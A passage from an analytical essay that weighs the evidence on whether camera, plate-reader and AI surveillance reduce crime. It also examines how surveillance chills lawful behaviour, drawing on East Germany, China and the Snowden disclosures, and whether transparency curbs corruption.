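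They put the program's cost at $350,000 and the number of crimes prevented at 420 a year, or about $830 per crime. They estimate that each reported crime costs Uruguay's government and private sector $4,200, so the program appears to save much more than it costs, even if they have overstated its effect by half.

Munyo and Rossi also cite a study of the Stockholm subway, where cameras reduced crime by about 25 percent but moved some of it elsewhere. According to SecurityWorldMarket, a review limited to studies with strong designs found that crime fell by 24 to 28 percent in streets and subway stations. These are much better results than Piza and colleagues found for city centers. Weaker studies may miss the effect because they compare troubled streets with quieter ones. But the strong studies come from only a few places, and other cities may not resemble them.

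China comes closest to the blanket coverage that Diamandis expects. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2014 and 2019, crime fell considerably faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. A city might buy more cameras because its crime is rising, so the study used only the differences in camera density that came from having camera manufacturers nearby. This method works only if those manufacturers affect crime solely through cameras, but a city with a successful electronics industry may also have more jobs, which could itself reduce crime.

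The researchers estimated that preventing each crime cost about $6,373, several times the figure for Montevideo. They also found that people in cities with more surveillance were more satisfied with the government and felt safer. Feeling safer is a benefit, but people who know the state is watching may hesitate to say in a survey that they are dissatisfied with the government.

### License plate readers

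License plate readers use software to read every passing plate, so they do not need a human observer. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, is the largest American supplier in the dispute over these readers. It operates about 120,000 cameras, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

A study by Flock and two outside criminologists found that one additional license plate reader per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1 percent higher clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting someone. Police1 reported the figure as proof in its headline, *Study validates impact of Flock Safety’s LPR technology on crime clearance rates*. But departments with more cameras per officer may also have more money, more detectives or easier cases. Flock has also said that its cameras are "instrumental in solving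 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." According to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, one of the academics who oversaw the study later questioned how the company had done it.

Independent researchers first studied plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In the first of two randomized experiments, Cynthia Lum and her colleagues sent patrols with readers to places with many car thefts and found no effect on theft. In the second, in Arizona, police recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but thefts did not fall. Koper and colleagues (2021), in *Do license plate readers enhance the initial and residual deterrent effects of police patrol?*, studied 785 patrols at 33 high-crime spots. Officers with readers found more stolen cars than officers without them, but did not deter crime for any longer after they left.

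Later evaluations covered other uses of the readers, and the Reason Foundation went through them critically:

- In Buffalo, New York, violent crime fell at roadblocks with plate readers in a simple before-and-after comparison. It rose once the researchers allowed for the seasons.
- In Charlotte, North Carolina, police solved more car thefts and robberies where there were more fixed cameras. The improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance after the researchers allowed for differences between the cases.
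- In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car thefts and property crime all fell after the network expanded. The city had started a separate crime program in the same month.

The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, published the largest study in 2026 and summarized it in City Journal. They used Flock Safety's records of when 216 police agencies switched on their first fixed camera, and compared these agencies with about 1,800 others. In the following year, vehicle theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, so a general decline in crime is an unlikely explanation. Flock says in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the data but did not pay for the research or influence the results.

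This is the best evidence so far that plate readers prevent a crime, but it has two weaknesses. First, the rise of about 16 percent in clearances for vehicle theft began before the cameras went live. Mourtgos and Adams think departments often buy cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft. Such a campaign would explain the early arrests, but it could also explain some of the fall in thefts. Second, Flock reports that the effect was concentrated in the places with the most car theft and concludes that cameras help most where the problem is worst. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, although the comparison group should remove part of it.

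Even if the estimates are correct, the effects are modest. Police nationally made an arrest in 8.2 percent of reported vehicle thefts in 2023. A 16 percent increase would raise that to about 9.5 percent, leaving more than nine in ten thefts without an arrest. Police recovered the typical car about six hours sooner, but they did not recover a larger share of stolen cars. Mourtgos and Adams say their estimate leaves out the drawbacks, including officers' misuse of the data.

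### Solving crimes and preventing them

Solving crimes and reducing crime are different effects, though supporters of cameras often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. In Medellín, cameras prevented crimes without helping the police solve any. In Arizona, plate readers helped the police find stolen cars and thieves, but car thefts did not fall. Solving crimes is worth doing for its own sake, and in theory it should deter others by raising the chance of punishment, but offenders may not notice a slight increase.

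Atlanta shows how hard it is to detect even an improvement in solving crimes. The city's police could view 3,300 privately and publicly owned cameras in November 2021 and 28,626 in July 2026, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). Using FBI data, the nonprofit newsroom found that clearance rates barely changed between 2021 and 2025 for robbery (25.5 to 25.4 percent), aggravated assault (37.6 to 37.8 percent) and vehicle theft (9.9 to 10.2 percent), while the rate for homicide fell from 53.4 to 48 percent. But the rate for drug offenses rose from 65.8 percent in 2021 to 90.1 percent in the first half of 2026.

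Flock's chief executive, meanwhile, said that one Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides in a year using the company's cameras. Both things could be true, because detectives who used a plate reader in a case might otherwise have solved it with a witness or phone records. Counting every case in which a camera played a part therefore overstates how many would have gone unsolved without it.

The Atlanta figures also have problems, because they come from a before-and-after comparison with no other city as a control. A wave of thefts of easily stolen Kias pushed the clearance rate for vehicle theft down to 3.9 percent in 2024, and without the cameras it might have been even lower. The reported rates also differ by source. Atlanta's police chief announced a homicide clearance rate of 77.55 percent for 2025, but the department's own reports to the FBI implied 48 percent, and the department did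 not explain the difference to the newsroom.

The same distinction applies to police facial recognition. A camera may already have recorded the attacker's face, and the software suggests a name. In the earlier invented figures for Nagin's chain, raising the chance of identification from 50 to 90 percent would raise the overall chance of punishment from about 12 to 22 percent if AI already detected nearly every offense, but only from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent if few people reviewed the recordings. Whether this would reduce violent crime depends on how many violent offenders think about identification beforehand. If violence fell after a city bought the software, it would also be hard to tell whether the software was the cause if the city, like Charlotte, was adding other tools at the time.

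Police send drones to emergency calls to put a camera over the scene before officers arrive. A drone can follow a suspect who would otherwise have escaped. This helps if someone calls during the offense, but Nagin found that most people call well afterwards. Faster drone arrivals don't by themselves show that more cases ended in an arrest or that fewer crimes happened.

### Speed cameras

Speed cameras are the best case for the idea that automatic watching improves behavior. A speed camera measures every passing car, the plate identifies the owner, and the fine follows without an arrest or a trial. If each of the four steps in the chain succeeded nine times in ten, a speeding driver would have a two-in-three chance of being fined, compared with a one-in-370 chance of punishment in the earlier example of a street camera whose recordings few people review.

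*Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), by researchers at the University of Chicago, Columbia and Rutgers, measured how speed cameras affect road safety in New York City. The city installed 2,000 cameras between 2014 and 2023. Because they went up at different times, the researchers could compare places that already had a camera with places that did not yet have one. They used records of 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. In the seven months after a camera was installed, collisions fell by 30 percent and injuries by 16 percent.

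Collisions fell gradually, by an average of 5 percent a month, which compounds to 30 percent after seven months (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). This is what one would expect if drivers learned from their own fines and other people's. In the hospitals that monitored hand-washing, by contrast, the benefit was greatest early and then shrank. Seven months is too short to rule out a similar loss of benefit on the roads, though regular fines may prevent it.

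The fall in crashes does not measure how much drivers slowed down, but it is arguably the more important result, since speed limits exist to prevent crashes. Injuries fell only about half as much as collisions, which suggests that many of the prevented collisions would have been minor. Deterrence was also far from complete. Although fines were close to certain, the cameras produced 18 million tickets, an average of 9,000 each.

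Few other offenses are as easy to police by camera as speeding. A speed camera only has to compare a car's speed with the limit, and cameras that enforce red lights and bus lanes make similarly simple checks. Recognizing an assault requires judging what happened and who started it. Even if software did this correctly, the police would still have to find the attacker and a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury. AI surveillance may therefore improve compliance with traffic rules more than it reduces the crimes that people fear most.

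### Siminoff's forecast

Jamie Siminoff, the founder of the doorbell-camera company Ring, told The Verge in October 2025 that with AI and "the right amount of technology", most "normal, average neighborhoods" could get "very close to zero out crime" within 12 to 24 months, "maybe even within a year." PetaPixel's *Ring CEO Claims AI-Powered Cameras Can Eliminate Most Crime* (2025) pointed out that such neighborhoods don't have crime waves. In a Verge passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon’s Ring*, Siminoff conceded that some crimes are impossible to stop, and the reporter noted that, according to research, today's video doorbells do little to prevent crime.

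The forecast's one-year deadline passed in October 2026, and its two-year deadline is October 2027. The results published since he spoke fall far short of what he predicted. The best new estimate for an AI-enabled camera is the 11 percent fall in vehicle theft, a single type of crime that plate readers suit unusually well. In a neighborhood with 20 crimes a year, the 13 percent reduction from the 40-year review would prevent two or three. Getting close to zero would mean preventing 18 or 19, including indoor crimes, which a doorbell camera cannot record and which the cameras in Montevideo did not reduce.

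Ring has retreated from the timetable. In February 2026, after an internal email with similar language leaked, the company said Siminoff had been describing the broad, long-term potential of its technology, according to Android Authority.

A month later, Siminoff made a different argument, about solving crimes. He told Fortune that police would probably have solved the case of Nancy Guthrie if there had been more cameras on her house, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. He may be right. Guthrie already had a camera, and Siminoff said its video seemed to be the best evidence the police had of what happened.

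## Effects of mass surveillance on lawful behavior

Researchers judged the street cameras in Medellín and Montevideo by the crimes they prevented. That measure leaves out law-abiding people who changed their behavior. Someone who skips a demonstration, drops an online search or stops confiding in a colleague does not appear in police statistics. These changes are hard to measure in any other way, because researchers must estimate what people would have done if nobody had been watching. Penney (2016) notes in *Chilling Effects* that even Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who wrote an early classic account of these effects, admitted in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about human behavior were "most likely unprovable." Since then, economists and legal scholars have partly overcome the problem using evidence from East Germany and China and traffic records from Wikipedia and Google.

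### Informers in East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was communist East Germany's secret police. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about one person in 75. The informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends. Their reports could send someone to prison, but could also make a student lose a university place or a worker miss a promotion. The relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too. Most people knew that informers were everywhere.

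*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines how this affected people after the state collapsed. It compares neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which had similar economies but often different numbers of informers. They also had the same laws, because the government in East Berlin made all the laws and the country's 15 districts only carried them out. But each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to keep its territory secure, and some recruited far more informers than others. Simply comparing counties with many informers to counties with few could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where it expected opposition.

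The comparison worked as follows:

1. For each county, the researchers calculated the average share of residents who were active informers between 1980 and 1988. It ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent, with an average of 0.38 percent.
2. They matched each county on a district border with the county across the border that shared the longest boundary with it, and compared people only within these pairs.
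3. They used only the part of the difference in informers that they could predict from the rest of each county's district. This excludes purely local reasons for recruiting more informers, such as an unusually rebellious town.
4. They took the outcomes from a survey that had followed East German households since June 1990, and assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

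The table shows the estimated effect of a typical difference in surveillance, about one more informer for every 700 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
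| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5 percent |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The effect on trust is small and the effect on political interest is moderate relative to the standard deviation, which measures how much people normally differ. The effect on voting would lower the share of people who intend to vote from about 80 to 76 percent. Political interest was already lower right after reunification, before citizens could apply to read their Stasi files in 1992, so learning the extent of the spying can't have been the main cause. The gap in incomes opened only in the mid-1990s, and lower education levels explain much of it. The effects had weakened somewhat by the late 2000s and were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under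 the Stasi.

The result depends heavily on the method. Across all the counties in the survey, people from places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship turned negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared people within pairs of neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. They suggest that the Stasi sent more informers to places that were already more trusting and prosperous. That is possible, but accepting the finding requires accepting the border comparison. The borders also made less difference than one might expect. Neighboring counties' shares of informers differed by 0.149 percentage points if the counties were in different districts and by 0.121 if they were in the same district. In the method's favor, the paired counties had not differed systematically in turnout, extremist voting or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, before the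 Stasi existed.

The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for the number of political arrests in each county. This suggests that the surveillance itself did harm, beyond the harm to people who went to prison.

It is less clear how much of this would happen under cameras. The loss of trust in other people may be particular to the Stasi's methods, because informers gave people a reason to suspect their friends and cameras don't. The loss of interest in politics could carry over more easily, since people need only believe that the state keeps track of who takes part. The study also compares more surveillance with less in a country where everyone lived under some. It doesn't measure crime, so it can't show whether East Germans stole less because of the informers. One of the densest surveillance networks in history also didn't keep the East German government in power. Dissent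 grew through the 1980s until the Wall fell in November 1989.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence on the technology that Ellison and Diamandis had in mind comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 news reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. About a quarter of the reports describe protests, and the rest describe public demands or threats, such as the threat of a boycott. The purchasing records include 28,023 contracts between security agencies, mostly local police, and companies that make facial recognition software.

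After unrest, police bought more of the software and more high-resolution cameras. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in its software purchases the next quarter. (A prefecture is an administrative area usually centered on a city.) In the year after buying the software, police hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. A government relying on informers would have needed many more willing people.

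Police bought the software where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it reduced later unrest. The researchers instead relied on local weather, such as rain or thunder, which affects whether people join in when unrest breaks out in several parts of China. They used 18 weather measurements to estimate how favorable conditions were for unrest, then checked whether equally favorable weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

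Increasing the police's stock of facial recognition software by one standard deviation reduced the effect of favorable weather on unrest by about a quarter. When police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was about half. The first estimate is imprecise, and in its simplest version the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Software purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so places that bought a lot of software may also have suppressed protest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no such effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run or technologically advanced local governments. Accounting for police hiring made almost no difference. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason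 for China's political stability.

The study can't show how the software affected protests. Police may have used it to recognize new faces at a protest, to follow people they already suspected, or to frighten others into staying at home. Only the last is deterrence in Ellison's sense. If police detained the organizers beforehand, fewer people would protest even if nobody had thought about the cameras.

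Cameras may well have benefited residents who never wanted to protest. Ma, Xu and colleagues found that, over roughly the same years, crime fell considerably faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and residents there felt safer. Beraja and colleagues, however, found that high-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest. One possible reason is that thieves try not to be seen, while protesters act in public and rely on the crowd for anonymity. If so, a camera alone can deter theft, but deterring protest also requires software that can identify people.

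Suppressing protest may also harm the government that does it. According to some of the research that Beraja and colleagues cite, reports of local unrest can help leaders in Beijing learn what local officials would rather hide. Ali and Bénabou's model suggests the same danger, because in it publicity hides changes in what people value. When a city is quiet, the government may not be able to tell whether residents are content or have stopped reporting problems.

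### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The documents revealed PRISM, a program for collecting data from internet companies. Public knowledge of the surveillance rose suddenly that month without a sudden increase in the surveillance itself, which makes the disclosures a useful test of Ellison's claim about people who know they are being recorded.

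Penney counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles' subjects were on a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Their combined views averaged 2.78 million a month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

Since that fall could have been part of a longer trend, Penney also fitted a line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it:

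views = β₀ + β₁ · month + β₂ · after + β₃ · months since June 2013

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the immediate jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Penney estimated an immediate drop of more than 30 percent. But views were unusually high in two months because wars in Gaza had sent readers to the article on Hamas, which had 1.2 million views in July 2014 compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 percent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

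Views of all of English Wikipedia also dropped at that point, by 15 percent, but then continued to rise. Penney therefore attributed at least 10 percentage points of the drop for the topics he studied to fear of surveillance. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew that the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is slightly below the middle, though Penney took it as a sign of avoidance.

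*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, *The Signpost*, praised the study's care but pointed out that it counted only desktop views of the sensitive articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The study's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered every platform, so some of the contrast between the two comes from this difference in counting.

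The most detailed criticism came from an opponent in court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had sued the NSA, and Penney defended his results on its behalf in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to answer him. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, raised several objections:

- Views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing in April had probably sent readers to articles such as "improvised explosive device", and their interest then faded.
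- Phones accounted for about 12 percent of Wikipedia views at the start of the study and 32 percent at the end.
- Fewer people use Wikipedia in summer, when schools are closed, and Penney made no correction for this.
- After a rough adjustment for phones, views of the 48 articles in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level, so there was no lasting decline.

The shift to phones could explain more than half of the fall in Penney's simple comparison. If it happened steadily while total readership stayed the same, it alone would have reduced average desktop views by about 12 percent between the two periods. It can't explain a sudden drop, but fading interest in the Boston bombing and the summer holidays might. Penney replied that a model with a break in June fitted the data better than models with a break in nearby months. Salzberg answered that this did not support Penney's case if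 the real pattern had several ups and downs and no single break. Salzberg was working for the government, but Penney's own graphs show the peak in April. The disclosures may have put some readers off, but the study does not establish that they caused a 25 percent drop or a lasting decline.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker ran a broader test with Google searches. According to the abstract on The Living Library, a research website, they tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, after independent raters had judged each term's sensitivity. People searched less for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall at 5 percent. According to Priceonomics, a data journalism site, users abroad cut back on personally embarrassing searches such as "escorts", but Americans did not. This suggests that Americans were worried about the government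 in particular, not about privacy in general.

The drop was small enough that most people must have carried on as before. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to say, as people on Twitter were, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to normal after a few months. Salzberg also noted that when Marthews and Tucker allowed for additional factors, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Even so, Tucker had seen many reasons to expect no effect at all, including that many people might not have been interested in the news (Wittes 2014, *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*). Together, the two studies support at most a small, temporary reduction.

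A small reduction could still matter if the people who stopped reading were students, journalists or voters trying to understand terrorism. That loss would have to be weighed against any crimes the surveillance prevented, but the NSA struggled to name any. Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents for The Guardian, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the success the NSA could show Congress for its bulk data collection was catching a single donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group.

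### Who decides what good behavior is

Ellison said that citizens would be on their "best behavior" but did not say who would define it. Becker's model of deterrence applies whether or not a rule is just. If a government punishes protest as well as theft, a camera network that deters theft can deter protest in the same way.

In the earlier invented figures, AI review raised a thief's chance of punishment 45-fold, from about one in 370 to one in eight. Suppose the same odds apply to a teacher who would lose a job worth $20,000 more than her next best one if the authorities identified her at a demonstration. Her expected cost of going is $54 with few reviewers, so she may well go, but $2,430 with AI, so she will probably stay at home.

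Dissent may be easier to deter than much ordinary crime. People who go to a demonstration, like car thieves and unlike most people in a fight, have usually had time to think about the risk. A government that punishes through employers or universities, as East Germany did, also does not have to prove anything in court, so the last step in the chain is much more certain than it is for theft. Some protesters want the authorities to see them, and anger at surveillance may bring out others, but the Chinese results suggest that these reactions do not always outweigh the fear.

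Historians describe the Stasi's informers as a means of "preventing trouble before it started". Oracle's sales page similarly advertises police tools with which crime "can be anticipated and prevented". Using such tools does not by itself make a police force like the Stasi, because that depends on what the force counts as trouble. A sales pitch about prevention is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which acts the system will look for and who can add to the list.

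Diamandis's advice to live so that "being seen costs you nothing" is also hard to follow because the rules can change after the cameras are in place. Someone who attended a lawful meeting years ago can't undo their attendance if a new government disapproves of the meeting.

### Whether democratic law can separate theft from dissent

Supporters of surveillance can reasonably reply that in a democracy, the legislature can leave protest unpunished, and a higher chance of detection makes no difference when there is no punishment. Police can then use cameras against thieves without frightening people at a lawful demonstration. Courts can enforce the distinction, and voters can remove a government that ignores it. The legal limits differ from place to place and need not be perfect, but people must be able to rely on them.

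Some of the evidence supports this reply. In China, the police's software reduced unrest but facial recognition in hospitals and schools did not, so the effect depends on who uses the technology and for what. The response to the Snowden disclosures was mild. In Penney's survey, people expressed only moderate concern about getting into trouble for reading the articles, which he found unsurprising because reading them was legal. Ball writes that after some initial outrage the world "largely shrugged", and life in London continues much as before despite cameras everywhere.

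Ball does not expect this calm to last, because he attributes it to the watchers' limited capacity to review what they collect. The NSA collected more data than it could analyze, and nobody looks at most of London's recordings. If people were unafraid because they correctly assumed that nobody was watching, their behavior at the time is a poor guide to how they would react to software that examines everything. In that case, the 2013 evidence would understate the effect of AI surveillance in a democracy. The evidence from East Germany and China probably overstates it, because those governments punished dissent more harshly and with fewer legal obstacles.

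Ball also describes how an American government might use such software against protesters without passing a new law. In his hypothetical case, federal agencies buy commercial data to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, AI-run personas join the private chat groups where people organize, and facial recognition alerts police when particular people cross a police line. The government then makes mass arrests on charges such as conspiracy or impeding law enforcement. Ball says all the technology exists and an administration could at least argue in court that the law allows it. It is uncertain whether the courts would agree, but a protester who expects to win in court a year later may still stay home to avoid arrest.

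Being identified can also harm people who face no legal penalty. An employer can decline to promote someone who appears in a video of a demonstration, and neighbors can shun them. A democracy can forbid some of this by law, but it can't easily control what people think of each other. Diamandis favors two-way transparency, which could make these harms worse by giving employers and neighbors, as well as the police, access to the footage.

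None of these studies compares lawful protest in a democracy with and without AI surveillance. The German and Chinese studies each compare places under a single authoritarian government, so they show that more surveillance can reduce political activity there, not that cameras would make a democracy authoritarian. The Wikipedia and Google studies cover people in democracies, but they measure what people look up online, not whether they attend protests where cameras could recognize their faces. A better test would follow democratic cities that start using facial recognition at different times, much as New York staggered the introduction of its speed cameras, and count how many people attend lawful demonstrations before and after.

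## Whether watching governments reduces corruption and war

In East Germany and China, the state watched its citizens, who had little chance to watch it back. Diamandis dislikes that arrangement too. He also applies his claim to governments, which he expects to steal and fight less once everyone can see what they are doing. If he is right, the same sensors that frighten protesters could also restrain officials.

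### Watching in both directions

David Brin, an American scientist and science-fiction writer, made the classic case for two-way transparency in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every lamppost. In the first, only the police see the pictures. In the second, any resident can look through any camera, for instance to check whether someone is lurking around the next corner. The second city bans cameras from many indoor places but not from police headquarters, where residents can watch the people who run the camera system.

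Brin assumed that cameras would keep getting smaller and cheaper, making a ban hard to enforce. He expected governments and the rich to find ways around it while everyone else obeyed. He argued that if the powerful are going to watch anyway, ordinary people should insist on watching too, so they can catch abuses. He also thought openness would discourage snooping, just as diners rarely stare at the next table because the people there would notice.

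Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who has worn cameras since the 1980s, put a similar idea into practice. He called it sousveillance, from the French word for "below", because people at the bottom of a hierarchy record those above them. In a 2003 article in the journal *Surveillance & Society*, Mann and two colleagues described openly filming the staff of shops that filmed their customers. The staff often objected.

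Phones have since made sousveillance common. The Minneapolis police first announced that George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". A bystander's video contradicted them, and in 2021 a jury convicted the police officer Derek Chauvin of murder. Filming did not prevent Floyd's death, but Chauvin would have been much less likely to go to prison without the video.

Bruce Schneier made the main objection in a 2008 *Wired* article, *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*. If two people of equal power learn the same things about each other, neither gains an advantage. But when a police officer and a driver see each other's identity cards, the officer gains more, because only the officer can make an arrest. Equal access makes both sides more likely to notice an offense, but it doesn't change who can punish one.

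Access may not be equal either. In *Visibility, Transparency & Trust*, Diamandis tells business owners that "anyone with an API key" will be able to check their claims. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software draw on a company's data, so "anyone" often means anyone the company agrees to serve. A resident with access to a million cameras would also need search software, which a police department can afford more easily.

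Brin replied that ordinary people already restrain the powerful through the press, the courts and elections, all of which depend on information. He also challenged his critics to explain how they would stop the powerful from watching everyone else. That is a fair challenge, but his examples support only the part of his proposal that concerns watching governments. Journalists, judges and voters need to see what officials do, but they can do their work without seeing what everyone else does. Schneier likewise favored openness for governments, because it narrows the gap in power, and privacy for citizens, because exposing them widens it.

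A defender of Brin could answer that the line between officials and citizens is hard to draw. A minister can hide a bribe in a cousin's bank account, and a law that protects every private citizen's finances would protect that account too. Brin also hoped that people would become more tolerant once they could see that everyone has something embarrassing to hide. Ali and Bénabou's model gives a reason to doubt this, since visibility in the model makes people hide unpopular choices.

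### Open records and corruption

Diamandis bases his claim about corruption on a 2023 review in the journal *Public Administration and Development* that covered 114 studies. He says it found that transparency measurably reduces corruption, "especially when citizens can act on what they learn." He does not say how large the reduction was or how many of the studies came from places where citizens could act.

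*Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), an earlier meta-analysis written for the Open Government Partnership, combined 56 studies and found that transparency reduces government corruption by a small but statistically significant amount. The effect was substantially larger for fiscal transparency and for information that governments put online than for freedom-of-information laws. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines budget transparency as disclosing fiscal information "in a timely and systematic manner", as quoted by U4, an anti-corruption research center. A journalist can read a published budget without having to ask for it, but needs to know what to request and be able to wait for the answer when using a freedom-of-information law.

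Even the small average may be partly misleading. Many studies in this field compare countries, and an honest government has less to lose by publishing its accounts, so honesty may cause transparency as well as result from it. Researchers also often measure corruption by asking people how corrupt their government seems. When a newspaper exposes a bribe, the government can seem more corrupt even as officials become more careful. *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?* (Chen, 2023) concluded that transparency needs reinforcement from other mechanisms of good governance.

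Diamandis also credits the Romanian political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi with showing that financial disclosure and access to information can substitute for honest institutions where the rule of law is weak. "Citizens become the enforcement mechanism when the courts won't be," he writes. In her wider work, Mungiu-Pippidi describes corruption as a balance between opportunities, such as concentrated power and public money that officials can hand out at will, and constraints, such as independent courts, a free press and citizens who are able to organize. Disclosure can therefore partly make up for weak courts, but only if people outside the courts are free to use the information.

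Governments can also adopt a transparency law and then publish very little. In *Transparency and corruption* (2022), Mungiu-Pippidi proposed an index of "real" transparency, based on what citizens can find, such as spending records and officials' declarations of assets. Corrupt governments have good reason to pass a transparency law without putting it into practice, since international agreements reward them for passing it.

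### What happened when auditors came

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports a field experiment in Indonesia that avoids most of these problems. More than 600 villages on Java were about to build roads with money from a national program, and Olken randomly varied who would check the spending. Normally, a village had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Some villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at an open village meeting. In others, Olken tried to strengthen monitoring by the villagers themselves. Hundreds of villagers received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages they also received anonymous comment forms.

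To measure theft directly, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, gravel and rock they contained. His team also collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. They used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's official accounts as missing money. Without a guaranteed audit, about 28 percent of reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced that by about 8 percentage points, to roughly 20 percent.

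The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on the total loss. They reduced the theft of wages but not the theft of materials, which accounted for most of the loss. Villagers could easily detect stolen wages because they were the ones left unpaid. Few villagers can tell how much gravel lies under a road, and each loses only a little when some is missing.

This result supports the general claim that officials behave better when they expect somebody to check on them. Audits by a higher authority with the right expertise, as in Ellison's scheme, worked much better than the public watching that Diamandis favors. But the support for Ellison is limited, because about a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults that were not enough for a prosecution, so an audit did not necessarily lead to punishment.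 The audits also changed the form of the corruption, as officials hired more of their relatives to work on the roads.

Citizens had more influence in Brazil, where they could vote corrupt mayors out. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery, audited their use of federal money and published the results. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose reports came out before the 2004 elections with mayors whose equally bad reports came out afterwards. When a report listed two corrupt violations, publishing it before the election lowered the mayor's chance of reelection by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. In another study, with Eric Avis, they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent, and they attributed most of this to officials' fear of legal action.

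Information can also change citizens' behavior without stopping officials' misconduct. *Transparency*, an article by the International Growth Centre, describes villages where community radio taught people about health and schooling. More children learned to read in villages with better radio access. Better-informed households were also more likely to get bed nets against malaria, but they bought them from government officials who were supposed to give the nets away and who kept charging for them.

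According to The Loop's *How corruption drives political participation*, educated and politically interested citizens are likely to react to endemic corruption with resignation rather than indignation. In theories of accountability, these are the people who are supposed to lead the resistance. Repeatedly exposing scandals could therefore weaken the public pressure that disclosure relies on, especially if nobody goes to jail.

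All this evidence is about people watching officials, so it can't show that officials should watch people. Some of the reasons for watching officials are also reasons against letting them watch the public. The public has a claim to see what officials do because they spend other people's money and can retaliate against those who complain, while a pedestrian has no such power over the police.

The Indonesian roads also suggest a limit to what satellites could detect. Will Marshall told Diamandis, "If you build a school, we're going to see the school," and a picture from orbit could expose a mayor who billed for a school and built nothing. But the Javanese officials built their roads and stole part of the gravel, and at a resolution of 30 centimeters, a thin road looks the same from above as a full-depth one.

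### How information could prevent a war

Marshall's larger claim is that wars happened "mainly when there's been misinformation, a lack of information", so that leaders had to guess. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how this could work, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon tried to explain why they fail to find it.

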